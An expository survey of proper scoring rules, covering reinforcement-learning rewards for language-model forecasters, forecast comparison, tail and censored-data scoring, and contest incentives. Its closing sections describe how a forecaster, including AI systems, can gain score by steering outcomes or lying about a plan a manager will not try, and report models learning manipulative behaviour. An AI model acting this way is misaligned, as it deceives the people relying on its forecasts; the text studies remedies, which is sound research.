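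Part of RLCR's improvement came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that step at test time, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The same instructions lowered the error of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to only 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Forecasting real events

Proper rewards suit questions about future events because even an excellent forecaster cannot be certain of the answer. Researchers collect questions whose outcomes are now known, show the model only information from before the outcome, and reward it based on the probability it states.

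*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the negative Brier score. The model sometimes failed to give a valid probability. One version of the reward penalized such responses by 1, the worst possible Brier score, and another by 0.25. The milder penalty does not encourage the model to avoid forecasting, because an honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. *FutureWorld* (2026) also uses the negative Brier score, but trains on a stream of new questions as events resolve. Over eight days of training, accuracy on 500 test questions generally improved.

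Each event happens only once, so a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can overfit to their outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100% after enough passes through the data, and suggests stopping training early.

Open-ended questions raise another problem, because RLCR's reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard ones. The expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, while raising it from 80% to 85% adds 0.0825. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, suspected that a Brier reward alone discourages exploration for this reason. When they added a separate reward for accuracy, the model gave more right answers with an equally good Brier score on their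 validation questions. It answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of cases and made low-confidence guesses instead.

### When the optimiser undoes the rule

A proper reward can still produce badly calibrated forecasts if the training algorithm changes it. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average is harmless, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the division causes overconfidence.

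To see why, suppose a group's forecasts are all close to q, with a small spread. The spread of their rewards is proportional to the slope of the score, S₁′(q) if the event happens and S₀′(q) if it does not. For every smooth proper rule, the second slope is q/(1 − q) times the first in size. If q is above one half, rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the lessons from those cases more. The update then points towards a forecast with odds of

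p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

instead of p/(1 − p). If p and q are both 0.7, the new target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and it keeps rising towards 1. Changing from the log score to the Brier score would not help, because the ratio of slopes is the same.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a log reward on simulated events whose true probabilities they knew. With the division, forecasts went to the lowest or highest value allowed, and the calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without it. They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Removing the division lowered the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the fault.

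*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several outcomes, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious or move probability between outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both the log score and the Brier score, whichever was the reward.

### Comparing five rules as rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the division and compared five strictly proper rules, keeping all other settings the same. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news and tested it on 965 others. Two of the rules, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 8), were from the beta family. The first puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and the second puts most of it near one half.

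| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Every trained model did better than the untrained one, and most of the differences between rewards were small. In this table, the log-trained and Brier-trained models each did best on the score used to train them, but this did not hold when Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rewards. The log-trained models then had the better average on both scores. Their mean Brier score was 0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models, whose individual scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682.

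The Beta(8, 8) model did worst of the five, even when scored by Beta(8, 8) itself. The likely reason is that this rule gives an error in a forecast near 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight of an equal error near 0.5. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many good forecasts were at low probabilities, where the reward was nearly flat. The model also wrote about seven times as much text as the spherical model, so the runs did not use equal computation. All five runs shared the same training settings, and the other rules might do better with settings chosen for them.

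Turtel and colleagues also limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 to prevent infinite log penalties. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance gets the same score for reporting 0.0001 as for reporting 0.001. The limits also reduce the penalty for extreme overconfidence, one of the main differences between the log score and other scoring rules.

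### Better evidence or better probabilities

A forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence can improve its score by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet trains both skills with one Brier reward. It forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome and receives a separate reward for each forecast. On 230 new events, training lowered the Brier score, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on only one date per event reached 0.668. A forecast that gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

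To separate skill at finding evidence from skill at turning it into probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved these models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. Some of it did not depend on evidence, since the trained model still scored 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

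## What can a score tell us when forecasts are compared, and when does it mislead?

### Scores on the same cases

To compare two forecasters, we average the difference between their scores over the cases both forecast. With enough cases, this average approaches the difference between their divergences, but with few cases it also depends heavily on chance.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 on every occasion, and forecaster A reports 0.7 while B reports 0.6. Under the Brier score, A's penalty is 0.07 lower than B's when the event happens and 0.13 higher when it does not. A's expected advantage is therefore 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per case. But the difference in penalties has a standard deviation of 0.092, so its average over n cases has a standard error of 0.092/√n. A's expected advantage reaches two standard errors only after 336 cases. After 100 cases, B still has the better average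 about 12% of the time.

If A and B had forecast separate sets of these events, the luck in the two sets would not cancel, and each would need 1,680 cases. Separate sets can also differ in difficulty, so a forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can get a low average score by picking easy ones.

These standard errors assume that the cases are independent, but daily forecasts often go wrong for several days in a row. If score differences one day apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of the average is about three times what it would be with independent cases. Diebold and Mariano (1995) introduced a test that allows for such correlation. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) presents tests for models that may be misspecified. These tests keep the effect of estimating parameters from limited data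 in the comparison, so a simple method can win because its parameters are easier to estimate.

### Calibration and discrimination

A lower average score does not show why one forecaster did better. To find out, we can split the expected score of any proper rule into three parts. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster issued the forecast Q, and let P_Q be the distribution of outcomes on those occasions. Let P̄ be the distribution of outcomes over all occasions. Then

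expected score = E[D(P_Q, Q)] − E[D(P_Q, P̄)] + H(P̄).

Waghmare and Ziegel call these terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. To derive the formula, we start with the occasions when the forecaster issues Q. The expected score of Q on those occasions is H(P_Q) + D(P_Q, Q), and the expected score of P̄ would be H(P_Q) + D(P_Q, P̄). The average of the second score over all occasions is H(P̄), so the average of H(P_Q) is H(P̄) − E[D(P_Q, P̄)].

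In the earlier example, the chance of rain is 0.7 on cloudy days and 0.2 on clear days. The overall chance is 0.45, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score is 0.2475 for every forecaster.

| Forecast on cloudy days, clear days | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.210 |
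| 0.2, 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.435 |

The forecaster who always reports 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, but that forecast can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster who reports 0.9 or 0.1 exaggerates but still scores better. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above one half makes the right choice every day with the exaggerated forecasts. With the constant forecast, they never carry one, which is the wrong choice on every cloudy day.

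The forecaster in the last row swaps the two kinds of day. Discrimination is as high as before because it measures how much the outcomes differ between forecasts, not whether the event happens more often when the forecast is higher. A user with past records could correct this forecaster by reading 0.2 as 0.7 and 0.7 as 0.2, but no such correction can help the forecaster who always says 0.45.

Estimates of miscalibration from data are biased upward. If an event has probability p when the forecast is q, and it happens on a fraction p̂ of n such occasions, then (p̂ − q)² exceeds the true squared gap (p − q)² by p(1 − p)/n on average. For ten forecasts of 0.7 when the true probability is also 0.7, the expected squared gap is 0.021, almost as large as the exaggerating forecaster's real miscalibration. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) from the estimate removes this bias.

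A score can also be split into bias, information and noise. Turtel and colleagues did this for their language-model forecasters and found differences between the training rewards that did not appear in the average scores.

### When proper rules disagree

Proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Suppose an event has probability 0.05, and two forecasters report 0.001 and 0.15.

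| Forecast | Brier divergence | Log divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.051 |

The forecast of 0.001 has the better expected Brier score, and the forecast of 0.15 has the better expected log score. These are exact expected values, so more data would not make the two rankings agree. A small sample could hide the difference, though. In 20 cases, there is a 36% chance that the event never happens, and then 0.001 scores better under both rules.

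Which forecast is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.05 and a precaution costs 1. If the event would do damage of 50, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.02. People who rely on the forecast of 0.001 skip it and have an expected loss of 2.5, while people who rely on the forecast of 0.15 take it and lose only 1. If the damage is 10, the threshold is 0.1, and people who rely on the forecast of 0.15 spend 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

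*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) gives conditions under which such reversals cannot happen. Both forecasters must use correctly specified models with no estimation error, and one must have all the information the other has. Each then reports the true distribution given what they know, and extra information used honestly cannot raise the expected score under any proper rule.

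If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule, even when both forecasters are honest and perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has an overall probability of one half. Forecaster A always has a weak clue and reports 0.25 or 0.75, equally often. Forecaster B learns the outcome for certain one time in five and otherwise reports 0.5.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
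|---|---|---|
| A, weak clue every time | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| B, certainty one time in five | 0.2000 | 0.555 |

Breaking these scores down into losses at each decision threshold shows that people whose threshold lies between about 0.31 and 0.69 do better with A, and everyone else does better with B.

Patton shows that forecasts of an average have the same problem, since the true mean minimises many loss functions. One example uses data in which each value depends on the previous five. A model with all five lags has the right form, but a model with only two has fewer parameters to estimate. When both were fitted to 36 observations, the five-lag model had the lower squared error, but the two-lag model had the lower loss when errors at one end of the range were given enough extra weight. For US inflation, Federal Reserve staff forecasts had a lower squared error than a survey of professional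 forecasters, which in turn had a lower squared error than a survey of consumers. These rankings also changed under losses that penalised errors in one direction more heavily.

Patton concludes that forecasters should know the exact loss function in advance, since asking for "the mean" or "the distribution" does not tell them which errors matter most. Announcing the rule early also prevents the evaluator from manipulating the ranking by picking a rule after seeing the data, a risk that *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) points out. That paper also recommends that the rule reflect the user's real costs where the user knows them. If many users have different costs, we can check whether one forecast does better under every suitable loss function, which *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls dominance. Neither forecaster dominates in the last example.

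### Scoring extreme events

After a disaster, people often look back to see who predicted it. Scoring forecasts only on cases where a disaster occurred is improper, even with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose each day has a 10% chance of a storm with winds of 40 metres per second, and otherwise the wind is 10 metres per second. An honest forecaster states these probabilities every day, while an alarmist always predicts a wind of 40 with certainty. On storm days, the alarmist has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0 and the honest forecaster has 24.3, where lower is better. Comparing forecasts only on storm days therefore favours the alarmist, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

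The general reason is that selecting cases by their outcomes changes the distribution that the score rewards. If we multiply a proper score by a weight k(x) that depends on the outcome, its expected value is

Σ p(x) k(x) S(x, Q).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score when outcomes come from a distribution proportional to k(x)p(x), so the best forecast is that distribution rather than P. For example, if k is 1 for storms and 0 for calm days, the best forecast gives a storm probability 1.

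We can repair this by putting the weights on thresholds and scoring every day. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 2011 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan, is

S(x, Q) = ∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt, with w(t) ≥ 0.

The term at each threshold t is a Brier score, so the weighted total is proper. Let the weight w be 1 above 30 metres per second and 0 below. The honest forecaster then scores 8.1 on storm days and 0.1 on calm days, averaging 0.9. The alarmist scores 0 on storm days but 10 on calm days, averaging 9.

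With this choice of weights, we can compute the score by replacing every wind speed below 30 with 30, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applying the ordinary CRPS. This also works when the forecast is a set of samples. The score is not strictly proper, because it ignores how the forecast divides its probability below 30. A small positive weight on speeds below 30 would make it strictly proper.

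The log score has a similar version. We record the exact wind speed if it is above 30 and only "30 or less" otherwise, then take the log score of the recorded outcome. This is an ordinary log score for a less detailed outcome, so it is proper.

A proper weighted score still needs enough extreme events. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score. If storms occur on 1% of days, a thousand days of data include only about ten storm days.

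### What average scores cannot show about tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that expected scores cannot separate distributions by properties of their far tails, which lie beyond anything in the data. For example, an insurer might want to know how quickly the probability of a flood falls as its size increases.

A forecast can have a log-score divergence near zero and still get the tails badly wrong. Let P be the standard normal distribution, and let Q be a mixture that draws from P with probability 0.999999 and otherwise from a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The density of Q is at least 0.999999 times that of P everywhere, so if P is the true distribution and Q is the forecast, the divergence is at most about 0.000001 nats. Yet the probability of a value more than 10 from zero is about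 1.5 × 10⁻²³ under P and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ under Q. Making the Cauchy part rarer brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but the far tail of Q always has the Cauchy shape.

Asking forecasters to report only a number that describes the tail does not help either. Suppose a score had its lowest expected value only at the correct number. If we mix two distributions whose tails have different numbers, the mixture has the number of the heavier tail, however small that distribution's share. But the expected score of each number is linear in the share, and the number with the lower expected score changes as the share goes from 0 to 1. The two expected scores must therefore be equal at some share in between, which contradicts the assumption because only one of the numbers is correct there.

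With enough storms, we can still compare forecasts of winds above 30 metres per second. But this result means we cannot conclude from a good average score that a model has the right kind of tail.

### When some outcomes are missing

Medical studies often forecast how long patients will survive. Some patients leave the study or are still alive when it ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least until a certain time. Statisticians call such outcomes *censored*. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021), David Rindt and colleagues showed that two popular scores for these data, the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score, are improper. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that these scores are unfit for evaluation and estimation.

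A small example shows the fault in the survival-CRPS. Suppose a study starts with 100 patients and 20 die in the first year. Half of the 80 survivors then leave for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 40 who stay, 10 die in the second year. The second-year risk for a survivor is 0.25, so the chance of dying within two years is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

The survival-CRPS penalises a forecast at each time for which the patient's status is known. Two years after the start, the status is known for 30 patients who have died and 30 who are alive. The best-scoring forecast of death within two years is 0.5 instead of 0.4, because the score leaves out the survivors who left the study but counts everyone who died before they could leave.

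Rindt and colleagues proved that the classical log-likelihood for censored data is proper. For a patient who died, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the density at the time of death. For a patient who left the study, it is minus the logarithm of the probability of surviving beyond the time they left. In the example, the best yearly risks are 0.2 and 0.25, which give the correct 0.4. The method assumes that, given the patient's inputs, leaving the study is unrelated to the risk of death.

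### Prizes, risk and delay

Even a proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want to minimise its expected value. Many contests give a prize to whoever has the best score, so forecasters want to maximise their chance of coming first instead.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, and so expects to win with probability 20%. If the first instead reports just above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their expected chance of winning to 80%.

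Contestants sometimes choose their forecasts to win a prize. Andrew Landgraf created the winning model in the 2017 edition of an annual contest, run by the machine-learning platform Kaggle, to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He said he had modelled the other competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic choice of winner can make honesty strictly best. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways for the winner to depend on the outcomes, so some different reports must give the same chance of winning. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each wins with probability

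½ + ½ (the other's score − one's own score).

A forecaster's own report does not affect the other forecaster's score, so each does best by reporting honestly. However, the winner is decided largely by luck. In the example, if the event happens, honest reports give the forecasters winning chances of 48.5% and 51.5%. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries. The chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

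Lotteries also help with forecasters who dislike risk. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus the Brier score, and their satisfaction is the square root of the payment. If they believe an event has probability 0.7, their best report is about 0.65. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a correction for a forecaster whose preferences we know. In this case, the correction is to pay the square of the original amount. A lottery for a fixed prize works without that knowledge, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it.

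The timing of payment can distort reports too. If we pay for a five-year bankruptcy forecast once the outcome is known, we can pay as soon as the company goes bankrupt, but if it survives, we must wait until the five years are over. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that honest reporting is then no longer the best strategy for a forecaster who values later payments less. Discounting multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the outcome, like the weights k(x) on storms. For example, suppose a forecaster discounts by 10% a year, believes the probability of bankruptcy is 0.5, and expects any bankruptcy to happen after one year. The forecaster's best report is about 0.59.

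### Forecasts that change the outcome

The definition of a proper rule holds P fixed while Q varies, so it assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. John McCarthy's 1956 paper on paying forecasters stated this assumption, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). But a published forecast of a traffic jam can send drivers elsewhere, and a forecast of a bank run can start one. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*.

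Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what a forecaster would report in this case. They were partly concerned with AI systems that would only answer questions about the future, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design. Let f(q) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported q. An honest report is one that remains correct after publication, so that f(q) = q. The expected score of any report is

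H(f(q)) + D(f(q), q).

Usually a forecaster can reduce only the divergence. Here they can also reduce the entropy, by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose that reporting a forecast q makes the event's real probability f(q) = 0.525 + 0.25q. The only honest report is 0.7, since f(0.7) = 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A report of 0.8 raises the real probability to 0.725 and has an expected score of 0.205. This score is better, even though the forecast is wrong by 0.075, because the outcome has become more predictable.

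Calculus shows that this is the usual case. For a smooth binary rule with threshold weights w, the slope of the expected score is

f′(q)H′(q) + w(q)(q − f(q)).

The second term is zero at an honest report. The first term is zero there only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the entropy is at its peak. Otherwise, a small move away from honesty improves the score. If the best report q is not 0 or 1, the size of its error is |f′(q)H′(q)|/w(q), which is 0.25 × 0.6/2 = 0.075 in the example.

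When forecasts influence outcomes more strongly, the results can be much worse. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, three different forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are honest, because readers' reactions can make any of them accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one that usually avoids a run. Under the example's formula for f, reporting that a run is certain gets the best expected score, 0.054, and a run then follows 94.6% of the time.

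They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. Under the Brier score, the Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

### Remedies for steering

For a binary event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make the error as small as we like. The error depends on the ratio of |H′(q)| to w(q), and the entropy H(q) = −exp(Kq) keeps this ratio at 1/K everywhere. If f has a slope of 0.25, K = 25 limits the error to 0.01. But the rule then penalizes the same small mistake about 65 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

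We can instead change how the forecaster uses the score. The forecaster treats the outcome distribution that its last forecast produced as fixed, publishes the forecast that scores best against it, and repeats. In the first example, starting from 0.8, the next forecasts are 0.725, 0.706 and 0.702, approaching the honest 0.7. Retraining a model on the outcomes of its earlier forecasts can work this way. The forecasts end up honest, but the starting point determines which honest forecast they reach. In the bank-run example, starting below 60% leads to 10%, and starting above 60% leads to 90%.

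Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

Later work often uses conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a large outbreak with and without social distancing. If a forecast affects the outcome only through people's decision, conditioning on that decision removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence which decision people make.

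Suppose a project has a 0.5 chance of success under plan A and 0.25 under plan B, and a manager will choose the plan with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that plan A has only a 0.2 chance, the manager chooses plan B, the expected score improves to 0.19, and the lie goes undetected because nobody tries plan A.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper rules cannot prevent this in general, and offer two solutions. The manager can reward the forecaster mainly for the project's success and add a small proper score. The addition must be too small to make a worse plan attractive, so the manager needs to know roughly how much better the best plan is. Alternatively, the manager can pay according to an estimate of the divergence, which removes the advantage of an easier problem. For the Brier score, the estimate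 for a plan is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

the corrected measure of miscalibration from above. It needs at least two outcomes for each plan that the manager tries. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about an untried plan, but does not lose anything either.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the advantage by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Because they all face the same outcome, the entropy cancels, as it does when we compare forecasters on shared cases, so a forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager towards plan B.

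The manager also needs a rule for handling disagreement, such as using the most favourable forecast for each plan. Suppose both forecasters say that plan A has a 0.2 chance when the true chance is 0.5. Either can gain by telling the truth, because the manager will then choose plan A and the other's forecast will be wrong by 0.3. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the best plan and receives accurate forecasts for it. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. In a toy environment, training models on this relative score made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.
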